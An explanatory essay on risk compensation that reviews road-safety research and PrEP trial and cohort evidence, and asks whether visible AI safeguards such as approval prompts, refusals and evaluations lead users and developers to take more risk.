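# Do visible safety measures lead AI developers and users to take more risk?

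## What risk compensation is and when it can occur

Risk compensation is people's tendency to take more risk when they believe their risk has fallen. A driver whose car has better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely, which cancels some of the added safety. Hedlund, who reviewed the idea in a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention specialists, wrote that people "use up" the extra safety through riskier actions. The offset is the share of a safety measure's expected benefit that riskier behaviour cancels. It can be partial or full, or it can exceed the benefit and leave people worse off than before.

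The same worry now applies to artificial intelligence (AI). Companies build safeguards into AI systems to limit the harm the systems can do in use. In a refusal, the system declines a request it judges harmful. A content filter is a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. An approval prompt asks the user's permission before an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, takes a step such as deleting a file. Companies also run evaluations, which are tests of what a system can do or tends to do, often before release. Many publish a safety framework, a policy on which safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further or releases it. If users and developers respond to these protections as some drivers respond to brakes, the protections will reduce harm less than their designers expect. Research on that possibility is new, and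 its concepts come from decades of research on cars and medicine.

### Peltzman, Wilde and the size of the effect

The suspicion that people respond to safety measures by taking more risk is older than the term "risk compensation". Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, traces it to Gibson and Crooks, who argued in 1938 that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer, because drivers would learn the new stopping distance and keep the same relative margin. A decade later, Smeed accepted that drivers tend to adapt in this way but saw no reason why the number of accidents should always return to exactly what it was before. Most of the later dispute is about whether the added risk fully cancels the safety benefit.

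The economist Sam Peltzman ran the best-known test of the idea. US rules of 1966 required carmakers to fit seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other devices, and engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been about 20 percent higher without them. Peltzman used earlier death rates to project what would have happened without the rules, allowing for factors such as income, alcohol and the number of young drivers. According to Vrolix, he found no fall in the overall death rate, but a shift in deaths from car occupants to pedestrians and an increase in accidents that damaged only property. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) described the evidence more mildly as "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

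In Peltzman's explanation, drivers accept some risk in exchange for what he called driving intensity: speed, thrills, and less effort spent on caution. A seat belt makes a crash at any given speed less likely to kill, so drivers choose more intensity, just as people usually buy more of a thing when its price falls. The model doesn't predict how much more, and a driver can speed up a little after the belt arrives and still be safer than before. Economists call risk compensation that reduces the benefit of a safety rule the Peltzman effect. In an interview with Chicago Booth Review, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he described the 1975 study as "primitive" and said that his critics dispute the size of the response in particular cases, not the basic theory. At least one reanalysis fits that description. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984)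 found some offset, but the devices' engineering benefits were much larger.

Wilde (1982), in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis*, made the stronger claim that the accident rate ultimately depends on one factor, the target level of risk, which is the amount of risk people will accept in exchange for benefits such as speed. *Accident Models* (2011), an article in the International Labour Organization's Encyclopaedia, compares the process to a thermostat. Drivers compare the risk they perceive with the risk they accept. When a wider road makes them feel safer than they need to feel, they speed up. Accidents rise, drivers notice, and they slow down until perceived risk matches the target again. On Wilde's account, only a change in the target permanently changes the accident rate, just as only a new thermostat setting permanently changes a house's average temperature. Wider lanes would therefore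 not reduce accidents permanently, but rewards for accident-free driving could.

Risk homeostasis is the stronger claim that people return to their earlier level of risk, fully offsetting the benefit of a safety measure. Its proponents often cite Sweden's switch from left-hand to right-hand driving in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped sharply, then returned to their earlier levels over about a year as drivers got used to the change. The episode shows that drivers respond to perceived danger, but it is weaker evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk, since drivers who first overestimated the new danger and then corrected their estimate would behave the same way.

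The road-safety researcher Rune Elvik also pointed out that the theory can accommodate any result, an objection reproduced in Masliah's *A Primer on Risk Compensation* (2018). If accidents stay level after a safety measure, that can be explained by a steady target, and if they fall, by a changed one. Without an independent way to measure the target, neither outcome could count against the theory. Masliah reads the road evidence as showing that adaptation tends to shrink safety gains but generally does not eliminate them.

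Critics often refute the stronger of the two claims and then discard both. *Give PrEP a chance* (Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, 2019) argues that HIV researchers should move on from the concept of risk compensation, but it treats that concept as the same thing as the thermostat claim. Evidence that seat belts save lives rules out a full offset from seat belts, but not an offset of a tenth or a third.

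The same paper more carefully distinguishes risk compensation from disinhibition, which is a loss of restraint whatever the perceived risk. A drunk person who becomes aggressive has stopped caring about the danger, even if they don't believe it has shrunk. Someone who is tired and approves an AI agent's fiftieth request of the day without reading it is closer to disinhibition than to risk compensation. Their carelessness may do as much damage, but correcting false confidence would not prevent it.

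### The arithmetic of the offset

Suppose a measure cuts the harm from each risky act by a fraction *e*, and people respond by increasing the number of such acts by a fraction *g*. Total harm becomes

(1 − *e*)(1 + *g*)

times what it was. Harm returns to its old level when this product equals 1, which gives a break-even growth of

*g* = *e* / (1 − *e*).

If a measure halves the harm per act, *e* is 50% and the break-even growth is 100%, so people would have to do the risky thing twice as often to wipe out the benefit. The ILO Encyclopaedia illustrates this case with an imaginary cigarette that is half as deadly, so smokers smoke twice as much. If a measure removes 90% of the harm, the break-even growth is 900%, so people would have to do the risky thing ten times as often. Few people have the time or the wish to increase an activity that much, so strong protections are hard to offset in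 full.

The offset can be calculated from the same quantities. The expected reduction in harm is *e*, the actual reduction is *e* − *g*(1 − *e*), and the share lost is *g*(1 − *e*)/*e*. If the number of acts grows by 20%, a measure that halves the harm from each act loses a fifth of its expected benefit, and one that removes 90% of that harm loses about a fiftieth.

This applies only to harm that the measure covers. Uncovered harm, which the measure does not protect against, grows in proportion to the number of acts, to (1 + *g*) times its former level.

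| Cut in harm per act (*e*) | Growth in acts (*g*) | Covered harm, before = 1 | Uncovered harm, before = 1 | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 0.60 | 1.20 | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.12 | 1.20 | 2% |
| 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 2.00 | 11% |
| 90% | 900% | 1.00 | 10.00 | 100% |

If a safety measure prevents 90% of one kind of harm per risky act, and people then take the risk twice as often, that harm still falls by 80%, but any harm the measure doesn't cover doubles. Anyone who looked only at the covered harm would see a success. Peltzman's pedestrians are an example of the uncovered harm, since a seat belt doesn't protect someone hit by a faster car.

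Harms that the measure does not cover also lower the break-even point for total harm. If *u* is their share of the original total, total harm becomes (1 + *g*)(1 − *e*(1 − *u*)) times what it was. With *e* at 90% and *u* at 20%, people are worse off overall once acts rise above about 3.6 times their former number, compared with ten times if the measure covered all harms. The formulas assume that the added acts are as dangerous as the old ones, but they may be more or less dangerous.

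Road researchers have used a similar formula for decades. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter by the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, gives the actual change in safety as (1 + *f*) times the change that engineers expect if nobody alters their behaviour. When *f* is 0 there is no offset, between 0 and −1 the offset is partial, at −1 it is full, and below −1 the measure reduces safety. *f* can also be positive, meaning safety improves more than expected, for example when fastening a seat belt reminds a driver that crashes happen.

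In one experiment in the chapter, drivers waiting at a junction on a private road judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming car. Better acceleration gave them an extra half second of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset about three quarters of the gain. Evans avoided the term "risk compensation" for such results because it names a cause when researchers have observed only a change in behaviour. The same caution applies to AI, because a company that releases more models after adding safeguards might have done so anyway.

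### Four conditions, and how AI users and developers meet them

People compensate for some measures and ignore others. Giguère, Béhanzin and colleagues (2019), in *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers*, a study from Benin of women taking a drug that prevents HIV, give four conditions that must hold before risk compensation can occur:

1. The measure is visible to the people it protects.
2. It makes them feel protected.
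3. They have a motive to take more risk.
4. They have the control and the opportunity to change their behaviour.

The list originated with Hedlund, who developed it for road safety. Steel beams inside car doors fail the visibility condition because most drivers do not know they are there. Brakes meet it well because drivers feel the difference at every stop. Several of the road studies that Vrolix reviews found stronger compensation for devices that prevent crashes, such as anti-lock brakes, than for devices that protect people during crashes, such as airbags. The conditions can also explain why compensation does not occur. Giguère and colleagues found no rise in unprotected sex. They suggest that the women may not have felt protected, because many took their pills irregularly, and may have had little motive to give up condoms, which also prevent pregnancy and other infections.

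All four conditions for risk compensation can hold when a programmer's AI agent asks for approval before it runs a command. The programmer sees the prompt, and will feel protected by it only if they believe that dangerous steps will trigger it. They have a strong motive to hand over larger tasks and read less of the output, since this saves hours, and they can usually do both unless an employer has locked the settings. Any extra risk would tend to appear in harms the prompt doesn't cover, such as a subtle error in the agent's code.

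Someone who asks for instructions for a weapon and is refused does not feel safer, because the refusal protects other people from him. If he rephrases the request or tries another system, that is evasion rather than risk compensation. Compensation could occur in an ordinary user who knows that the system refuses dangerous requests, infers that the answers it does give must be sound, and stops checking its medical or legal advice. Such a user may rarely see a refusal, so refusals meet the visibility condition less well than approval prompts do. A content filter that works unseen gives users even less to react to.

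A developer deciding on a release meets the first condition because it built the safeguards and commissioned the evaluations. Revenue and competition give it a motive. It also has a lot of control, although the law may limit this. A safety framework is a looser limit because the company that follows it also wrote it. It is less certain that the developer feels protected, and this depends on the measure. A working safeguard reduces the harm per use, while an evaluation by itself only changes what the developer believes. A reassuring result may correct an exaggerated fear, in which case a bolder release is reasonable, or it may be wrong. Vrolix describes a model by the traffic psychologist Klebelsberg that fits the second case: safety declines when people's sense of safety grows faster than safety itself.

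Unlike a driver, who would still have driven without a seat belt, a developer might not have released a model without safeguards. In that case, the model would have caused no harm without them, so their effect can't be expressed as a percentage reduction in harm. It is more useful to compare the harms and benefits of releasing the model with safeguards to those of holding it back. Safety frameworks explicitly allow for this trade-off, since they let a company go ahead once its safeguards are good enough.

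The biggest difference between drivers and developers is who bears the risk of a mistake. A driver who speeds up because of a seat belt bears much of the added risk, which limits how much drivers compensate. When a developer releases a riskier model, the added risk falls largely on others, such as victims of fraud or cyberattacks and users who follow bad advice. The company may face lawsuits and lose customers, but those losses can come late and be small compared with the damage. Economists have a related concept, moral hazard, which Vrolix describes as arising when one party has both the incentive and the ability to shift costs onto another. The standard example is an insured driver who takes less care. Findings about drivers could therefore understate how much developers would compensate. They could also overstate it, because a company can bind itself with written rules and outside review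 more easily than a person alone in a car can. AI users fall in between, depending on whether the files at risk are their own or someone else's.

### Why PrEP is a good test case

Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is medicine that people without HIV take to avoid catching it through sex or drug injection. In the United States it comes as two daily pills and two long-acting injections. People who take it as directed are about 99% less likely to catch HIV through sex, according to the US government page *Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis (PrEP)*. The World Health Organization's *Guidelines on lenacapavir for HIV prevention and testing strategies* recommends one of the injections, lenacapavir, which people need only twice a year. PrEP does not prevent pregnancy or other sexually transmitted infections (STIs) such as chlamydia, gonorrhoea and syphilis, according to *Preventing HIV with PrEP*, a page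 from the US public health agency, CDC. Condoms help to prevent all of these. Critics feared from the start that people on PrEP would stop using condoms and that other infections would spread. Earlier critics had similar fears about the contraceptive pill and needle exchanges.

PrEP is unusually informative about risk compensation because it protects against HIV but not other STIs. At 99% effectiveness, sex without condoms would have to rise about a hundredfold before HIV infections returned to their old level, so a very large change in behaviour could go unnoticed in HIV figures alone. Clinics also count other STIs, where such a change could show up. Rojas Castro and colleagues object that PrEP was never meant to reduce STIs and that the proper sign of risk compensation would be a loss of protection against HIV. They are right if the question is whether PrEP works against HIV, but STI rates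 are direct evidence of whether people changed their behaviour. That evidence is imperfect, because people on PrEP have frequent check-ups that find infections that would otherwise be missed, and because STI rates were rising before PrEP arrived. PrEP users are also more like drivers than AI developers, since they bear much of the added risk themselves.

Studies of PrEP report most of their results as relative risks with 95% confidence intervals. A relative risk is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another, so 1 means no difference and 1.2 means the first group's risk is 20% higher. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A wide interval that includes 1 is compatible with both no change in behaviour and a large change.

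## Randomised trials of PrEP

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets a treatment, so the groups start out alike and a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Most trials of PrEP also used a placebo, a dummy pill that looks like the drug, and blinding, which means that neither participants nor staff knew who had which pill. Blinding helps researchers measure what the drug does in the body, but it prevents them from measuring risk compensation because participants don't know whether they are taking the drug.

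### Why a placebo hides risk compensation

People compensate because they believe they are safer, and in a blinded trial both groups have the same grounds for believing it. If that belief leads some men to give up condoms, it does so equally in both groups, so comparing them can't reveal the effect. Researchers design trials this way because riskier sex in one group would distort their estimate of the drug's biological effect. Dunn and Glidden (2015), in *Statistical issues in trials of preexposure prophylaxis*, call blinded trials' inability to detect compensation "frequently unappreciated". They cite the European Medicines Agency, which had already warned that placebo-controlled trials run before licensing could not assess PrEP's effect on condom use.

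Comparing the same people before and during a blinded trial doesn't show whether PrEP leads them to take more risk. Participants know that their pill may be a placebo, and staff tell them not to rely on it. According to *Sexual behaviour, changes in sexual behaviour and associated factors among women*, a study from Tanzania, researchers are also ethically required to offer free condoms, counselling and treatment for STIs. Most HIV prevention trials give every group either a product or a placebo, so researchers can't tell how much of a change in behaviour comes from taking part in the trial.

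The same limitation applies to a common way of testing software. If an AI company switches on an unseen content filter for a random half of its users, it can learn how much harm the filter stops, but not whether users would become careless if they knew about the filter.

One team partly got round this problem by grouping participants by which pill they believed they were taking. In the iPrEx trial, researchers gave PrEP or a placebo to 2,499 men and transgender women who have sex with men, at 11 sites in six countries. HIV infections were 44% lower in the PrEP group, and the estimated reduction was 92% among people with detectable drug in their blood. After 12 weeks, staff asked participants which pill they thought they had. *No Evidence of Sexual Risk Compensation in the iPrEx Trial* (Marcus, Glidden and colleagues, 2013) used their answers. Of those who responded, 553 thought they had the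 drug, 223 thought they had the placebo, and 1,429 said they didn't know. The guesses were spread evenly across the drug and placebo groups, so Marcus and colleagues could study the belief separately from the drug.

The researchers focused on receptive anal sex without a condom, the behaviour most strongly linked to HIV infection in the trial. Among people who had not reported it before the trial, those who thought they had the drug were 0.9 times as likely to report it during the trial as those who thought they had the placebo (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.4). Anyone who had become less careful because of PrEP should have become more careful after stopping the pills, but people who thought they had been on the drug were no more likely to do so (relative risk 0.8, interval 0.5 to 1.3).

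Two findings didn't depend on participants reporting their sexual behaviour honestly. First, syphilis was about equally common whichever pill people thought they had been given. Second, people in the placebo group who wrongly believed they had the drug were unprotected, so any extra risk they took should have led to more HIV infections. Their infection rate was 0.8 times that of people who correctly believed they had the placebo, but the confidence interval ran from 0.4 to 1.8.

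People who later thought they had the drug had averaged 12.8 receptive partners in the three months before the trial, against 7.7 for those who later thought they had the placebo. A survey taken only during the trial could have shown that believers had more partners, leading readers to conclude wrongly that the belief was the cause. Marcus and colleagues suggest that people with many partners may instead have persuaded themselves they had the drug because believing so eased their worry. If a survey found that careless AI users trusted safeguards more, the same explanation could apply.

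The iPrEx analysis is weak evidence that PrEP has no effect on behaviour. Its interval of 0.6 to 1.4 is compatible with a 40% increase in the chance of starting condomless sex, and is this wide partly because the analysis left out the 1,429 people who made no guess. Most of the data came from interviews, in which people may understate risks. Participants also had little reason to feel safe, since nobody yet knew how well PrEP worked. Only a third of those who thought they had the drug rated it above 5 out of 10 for preventing HIV. For people who believed both that they had the drug and that it worked well, the interval was 0.3 to 2.1, which allows for anything from a two-thirds fall to a doubling.

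### Giving PrEP openly, now or later

To measure risk compensation directly, researchers need to randomise the knowledge of being on PrEP along with the drug. In a deferred-access trial, everyone gets the drug, but researchers choose at random who gets it immediately and who has to wait. Participants know which group they are in, so until the second group starts treatment, the groups differ both in the drug and in the sense of safety that comes with it. Researchers had already used this design in trials of male circumcision against HIV, as *Do Women Using Long-Acting Reversible Contraception Reduce Condom Use?* points out. AI companies that release a visible safeguard in stages could copy the design by choosing at random which users get it first.

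The main PrEP trial of this kind is PROUD, which McCormack, Dunn and colleagues (2016) ran at 13 sexual health clinics in England and reported in *Pre-exposure prophylaxis to prevent the acquisition of HIV-1 infection (PROUD)*. They enrolled 544 men who have sex with men, gave PrEP to 275 at once and asked the other 269 to wait a year. Men could join only if they had had anal sex without a condom in the previous 90 days and expected to again in the next 90.

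Three men in the immediate group and 20 in the deferred group caught HIV, or 1.2 and 9.0 infections per 100 people per year. The rate was 86% lower in the immediate group (90% confidence interval 64% to 96%). The difference was so large that in October 2014 the trial's steering committee ended the deferral and offered PrEP to everyone in the trial. The 86% excludes three men who already had HIV when they joined. Dunn and Glidden calculate that including these men lowers the figure to 78%.

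The 86% reduction in HIV infections already includes the effect of any change in behaviour. A placebo trial estimates PrEP's effect when both groups behave alike, whereas PROUD measured the combined effect of the drug, how regularly men took it, and anything they did differently because they had it. Even if the men on PrEP took more risks, this did not cancel all or nearly all of the drug's protection against HIV in this group.

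The 86% reduction in HIV infections in PROUD doesn't show that behaviour stayed the same. By the formula in the previous section, a drug that cut the risk per act by 93% would also produce an 86% reduction if the men given it doubled their risky acts, because 0.07 × 2 is 0.14. HIV infections were an especially poor indicator of behaviour in PROUD because all three in the immediate group were in men who apparently weren't taking the pills when they were infected.

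Other STIs, which PrEP does not prevent, are more informative. During follow-up, clinics diagnosed at least one bacterial STI in 57% of the immediate group and 50% of the deferred group. But men in the immediate group visited the clinic more often to collect prescriptions, so they had an average of 4.2 STI screens against 3.6, which creates testing bias. McCormack and colleagues therefore adjusted for the number of screens. They reported the results as odds ratios. The odds are the number of men with an infection divided by the number without, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, so 1 again means no difference.

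| Infection diagnosed at least once | PrEP at once | PrEP after a year | Adjusted odds ratio (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bacterial STI | 57% | 50% | 1.07 (0.78–1.46) |
| Gonorrhoea | 39% | 37% | 0.86 (0.62–1.20) |
| Chlamydia | 30% | 22% | 1.27 (0.89–1.80) |
| Syphilis | 11% | 9% | 1.29 (0.79–2.10) |
| Rectal gonorrhoea or chlamydia | 36% | 32% | 1.00 (0.72–1.38) |

The last row matters most because rectal infections are a sign of receptive sex without a condom, and the two groups had the same odds of these infections after adjustment. But the intervals are wide. If half of the deferred group had an STI, the interval for any infection would allow for about 44% to 59% in the immediate group, and the more usual 95% interval would be wider. The adjustment may also have removed part of a real effect, since men who take more risks get more symptoms and go for more tests.

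The only sign of risk compensation came from the questionnaires. After a year, 21% of the immediate group and 12% of the deferred group reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners in the previous 90 days (p = 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a trend at least this strong about 3% of the time). The total number of partners didn't differ significantly. Dunn and Glidden call the evidence marginal, and this was one of several comparisons. A quarter of the men did not return the one-year questionnaire, and so few completed the monthly questionnaires and daily diaries that the researchers could not use them to follow behaviour over time. In *Acceptability of an open-label wait-listed trial design*, a follow-up study of PROUD participants, more than a quarter said the questionnaires made it hard to report their sex lives accurately. Many judged risk by a partner's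 HIV status and treatment as well as by condom use, and the questions did not capture this well.

The STI results and the questionnaire result could both be right. The STI analysis counted men with at least one infection, not the number of infections. A man who would have caught gonorrhoea once anyway is still counted once if he catches it three times. A change in behaviour among a small minority with many partners could therefore spread more infections to other people while leaving the percentages in the table almost unchanged.

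The deferred group also had some protection while they waited, which made the difference between the groups smaller than that between having PrEP and having nothing. In that group, 85 men received a total of 174 courses of post-exposure prophylaxis, a month of HIV drugs started soon after a risky encounter. Others may have obtained PrEP elsewhere, and two men enrolled twice to get it. If these alternatives made the deferred group feel safer too, PROUD would underestimate how much PrEP changes behaviour. But some men may have put off risks because they knew PrEP was coming, which would make PROUD overestimate the change.

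Dunn, a co-author of the PROUD paper, and Glidden, a co-author of the iPrEx paper, considered PROUD the most robust evidence on risk compensation available in 2015. In *Oral pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP) to prevent HIV*, O Murchu, Marshall and colleagues (2022) reviewed 15 randomised trials published up to July 2020, with more than 25,000 participants. They found no difference between groups in condom use or number of partners, and no trial that reported a rise in STIs. Four trials found no change in condom use over time and four found an increase. The reviewers could not combine the results into a single estimate because the trials measured behaviour in such different ways.

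Fifteen trials had the same result, but 12 of them used a placebo and two compared forms of PrEP with each other. One of the placebo trials also had a group that took no pill, but it had only 58 participants in total. That leaves PROUD as the only sizeable comparison between people who knew they had PrEP and people who knew they did not. O Murchu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can draw conclusions about PrEP's effect on behaviour from people who don't know whether they are taking it. In their view, the blinded trials show instead that people who get condoms and counselling along with their pills generally don't take more risks over time.

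### Newer trials in Senegal and China

Two trials published in 2025 made open comparisons in other groups. Sex workers have a motive for risk compensation that the men in PROUD lacked, because clients pay more for sex without a condom. In *Effect of pre-exposure prophylaxis on risky sexual behaviour of female sex workers*, Toh, Lépine and colleagues (2025) tested whether PrEP led women in Dakar, Senegal, to use condoms less. They randomly assigned 500 women from an earlier survey, 300 to immediate referral to a PrEP service and 200 to later referral. Midwives and other sex workers then contacted the first group, explained PrEP and arranged appointments for those who agreed. Three to eight months later, interviewers asked both groups about their last three clients.

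Referred women reported more condom use. The share who had used a condom with all of their last three clients was 11.0 percentage points higher than among women who were not referred (95% interval 0.8 to 21.2), for whom it was about 68%. For the most recent client alone, the increase was 3.3 points (−4.0 to 10.6). These figures understate the effect of taking PrEP, because only 46% of the referred women were taking it when interviewed, and 11% of the others were taking it too. Toh and colleagues used only the differences in PrEP use produced by the random referral to estimate that taking PrEP raised condom use with all three clients by 25.8 points (5.2 to 46.4).

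This result is fragile. The analysis covers only 308 of the 500 women. The researchers couldn't trace or recruit 95, and another 97 were no longer doing sex work, partly because the national launch of PrEP came almost a year late. The losses were similar in the two groups, which limits the bias, but they left few women to compare. The researchers calculated that if PrEP use affected condom use as much as they had planned for, the study had a 24% chance of detecting the effect with the last client and a 62% chance with all three clients. They also calculated only a 0.3% chance that the increase with three clients was really a decrease, but this figure covers random error and doesn't account for false answers.

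Because women might well have answered falsely, Toh and colleagues also asked about condom use indirectly. In a list experiment, each woman hears several statements and says only how many are true for her. Half of the women hear a list with an added statement about condom use, and the difference between the two halves' average counts estimates the share who used a condom, without revealing any woman's answer. In the group still waiting for referral, the estimate from this method was about 15 percentage points lower than the one from the direct question, which suggests that some women had overstated their condom use. A second indirect method, the colorbox, which hides each woman's answer from the interviewer, gave about the same level as the direct question.

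Overstating condom use would distort the comparison only if it were more common in one group. That could easily happen if women who had just heard advice about condoms at a PrEP clinic felt more pressure to say they used them. With both indirect methods, the estimated effect of PrEP was still an increase, but it could have been due to chance. The study had no STI tests to check this against.

If the increase is real, it may be because health workers told women who came for PrEP to keep using condoms, and some women got free ones. Many of the women also evidently did not feel fully protected by the pill, which may be another explanation. Of 97 PrEP users, 20% thought they would be likely or very likely to catch HIV from an infected partner if they used PrEP alone, and 91% thought it very unlikely if they used both PrEP and a condom. Feeling protected is one of the conditions for risk compensation,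 and it was only partly met. Toh and colleagues warn that condom use could fall as trust in PrEP grows.

The trial from China suggests the opposite, but with even less certainty. *Tenofovir to Prevent HIV Infection in Western China* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,914 men who have sex with men in four western regions from 2013 to 2016. The men were randomly assigned to take tenofovir (one of the two drugs in the usual PrEP pill) every day, to take it only around the time of sex, or to take nothing. Everyone knew which group they were in, so the trial, like PROUD, was designed as a randomised comparison of behaviour.

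Men who took nothing reported the most condom use, followed by the daily group and then by those who took the drug around sex. The daily group also reported the most sex. Tao and colleagues call this disinhibition and suggest risk compensation as one of the causes. But behaviour was only a tertiary outcome of the trial, and they describe the ranking from a chart without giving the size of the differences or a statistical test. Randomisation may also have failed to make the groups alike. Allocation was meant to be equal, but the daily group had 584 men and the others 669 and 661, and the three differed in education and marital status. Many men dropped out, and the researchers filled in missing answers about condoms and partners with statistical estimates. The ranking justifies a closer look at open trials, but it can't be used to estimate the offset.

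HIV infections were about equally common in all three groups, at roughly 2 per 100 men per year. Poor adherence is enough to explain this, since men in the daily group took only 57% of their doses on average. Still, a man who stops using condoms because he has PrEP, then forgets his pills, is worse off than before. In the offset calculation, *e* is then close to zero, and even a small increase in risk cancels the benefit. An AI user who relies on approval prompts but has switched most of them off is in a similar position.

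### What the trials leave open

The comparison between taking PrEP and waiting for it lasted at most about a year for participants in PROUD and three to eight months for those in Dakar. Habits can take longer to change, especially if confidence grows as people use PrEP and stay free of HIV. Trials can't easily run for longer, because PrEP now has such a strong record that researchers would struggle to justify withholding it. Dunn and Glidden anticipated this difficulty for any future trial with a group that gets no PrEP. Toh and colleagues add that, over a longer period, more women in the waiting group would obtain PrEP and more in the other group would stop taking it, which would shrink the difference in PrEP use between the groups.

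A trial also measures only differences between its groups. If people not taking PrEP become less careful because they assume their partners are on it, both groups may change together, and the comparison will not show the change.

The men in PROUD were at unusually high risk. In the year before they joined, 64% had had an STI, and HIV was about seven times as common among those who waited for PrEP as national estimates implied for men at sexual health clinics. The men who came forward were therefore those with the most to gain from PrEP, but PROUD is less informative about risk compensation, because men who already have sex without condoms have less room to increase their risk.

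The largest change would come from men who had always used condoms and stopped because of PrEP. Dunn and Glidden wrote in 2015 that such men had not been eligible for any PrEP trial. The Chinese trial did not require recent sex without a condom, and 982 of the 1,739 men who answered the question said they had always used one over a six-month period. But Tao and colleagues report condom use only for whole groups, which does not show how many of these men stopped. Dunn and Glidden expected that clinics would not formally offer PrEP to consistent condom users, but that some of these men would get it anyway because strict entry rules are unrealistic. They thought any switch away from condoms would then be hard to detect.

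## Studies that followed people before and after starting PrEP

Most PrEP users never take part in a trial. They get the drug from a clinic, know what they are taking, and may stay on it for years. Researchers can follow them over time in a cohort study and compare their infections before and after they start PrEP. This allows more time for behaviour to change. But who starts PrEP, and when, is not random, so the comparison also reflects anything else that changes around the same time.

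Two such changes matter most. PrEP users get tested for STIs more often, which creates testing bias, as in PROUD. People may also start PrEP because their risk is already rising, for instance after a break-up, so their later infections would look like an effect of PrEP even if PrEP had changed nothing. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for taking a treatment (the indication) also affects the outcome.

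An AI company that compared incidents before and after adding a safeguard would face both problems. If new monitoring came with the safeguard, it would reveal incidents that the company used to miss. The company might also have added the safeguard because it was about to release a more capable model.

### Less condom use among men who already had sex without condoms

*Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection* (Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 17 open-label studies, in which participants knew they were taking PrEP. These were 15 cohort studies, an open-label extension of the iPrEx trial, and the PROUD trial. Nearly all the participants were men who have sex with men. Eight of the studies, with 4,388 participants, reported STI test results that could be combined into one estimate in a meta-analysis. The odds of a positive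 test were 1.24 times as high with PrEP as without it (95% interval 0.99 to 1.54). For rectal chlamydia, the odds were 1.59 times as high (1.19 to 2.13).

If men got more infections because they stopped using condoms, the increase should include rectal infections but few throat infections, since men rarely use condoms for oral sex. The meta-analysis fits this pattern, with no increase in throat chlamydia (odds ratio 0.93), but only two studies measured it and the interval was wide (0.53 to 1.62).

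Traeger and colleagues compared the share of people who tested positive, which reduces testing bias but can hide a real increase. A test at the first visit may detect infections that have built up over many months, while later tests detect only those caught since the last check-up, so the starting level looks too high.

The association was stronger in later studies. The odds ratio was 1.05 (0.86 to 1.27) in the four that finished collecting data before 2016 and 1.47 (1.05 to 2.05) in the four that finished later. Traeger and colleagues suggest that men had come to trust PrEP more, which would fit the condition that people must feel protected before they compensate. But STIs were also becoming more common in several countries, and with only four studies in each group, the difference could be due to chance.

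Thirteen studies asked about sexual behaviour. Most found signs of less condom use, but none found a significant rise in the share of men who reported any sex without a condom. Both can be true because many of the men already had some sex without condoms before starting PrEP. A man who went from using condoms half the time to never using them would report sex without a condom both before and after.

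Researchers found the change when they asked more detailed questions. In Seattle, the share of men who never used condoms rose from 10% to 24% in nine months. In Rhode Island, the average number of condomless sex partners over three months rose from 2.0 to 3.3, but the total number of partners did not change significantly. Of 188 men asked at a San Francisco clinic, 41% used condoms less after six months and 3% used them more. But in Montreal, 25% of men took more risks after three months on PrEP and 32% took fewer.

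A survey of AI users could miss a change in the same way. If most programmers sometimes approve an agent's command without reading it, asking whether they ever do so won't reveal a tenfold increase.

### A worked example from Denmark

Every Danish resident has a registration number that links their medical records, which lets researchers see when infections occurred. *Questioning risk compensation* (von Schreeb, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) used these numbers to collect the STI tests of 1,326 PrEP users in the Copenhagen region from January 2019 to June 2022. The researchers counted 35.3 infections per 100 person-years before PrEP and 81.2 on it, a rate 2.30 times as high. (A person-year is one person followed for one year. The paper's abstract misprints the unit as 100,000 person-years.) Their statistical model, which allows for how long they observed each person, gives a ratio of 2.15,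 which they then adjusted in two steps.

| Comparison of infections on PrEP with infections before it | Rate ratio (95% interval) | What the step is meant to remove |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2.15 (1.91–2.41) | – |
| Adjusted for age and number of tests | 1.35 (1.18–1.56) | Infections found only because of extra tests |
| Same adjustment, leaving out the six months before PrEP | 1.91 (1.56–2.35) | Infections that helped people qualify for PrEP |

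The first step adjusts for testing bias by estimating what the ratio would have been with equal testing in both periods. Before PrEP, people mostly got tested when they had symptoms or thought they had taken a risk. Once they started PrEP, clinics tested them every three to six months. The number of tests rose from 7,936 to 23,654, although the two periods had a similar total length. Rectal and throat infections often cause no symptoms, so routine tests find many that people would not have noticed.

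This adjustment can overcorrect. Genital gonorrhoea usually causes symptoms, so men tend to get tested for it anyway, and routine screening should find few extra cases. The ratio for this infection was 1.66 (1.24 to 2.23) before adjustment and 0.66 (0.45 to 0.96) after. The adjusted ratio would mean that PrEP prevented a third of these infections, but PrEP can't prevent gonorrhoea. Von Schreeb and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted figure may be falsely low. The unadjusted figure may therefore be the best evidence in the data that infections really increased.

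The share of positive tests is also hard to interpret. Clinics found 9.8 chlamydia infections per 100 tests both before and during PrEP. If chlamydia had stayed equally common, that share should have fallen, because more of the tests during PrEP were of people without symptoms, who should be less likely to be infected than people who suspect something is wrong.

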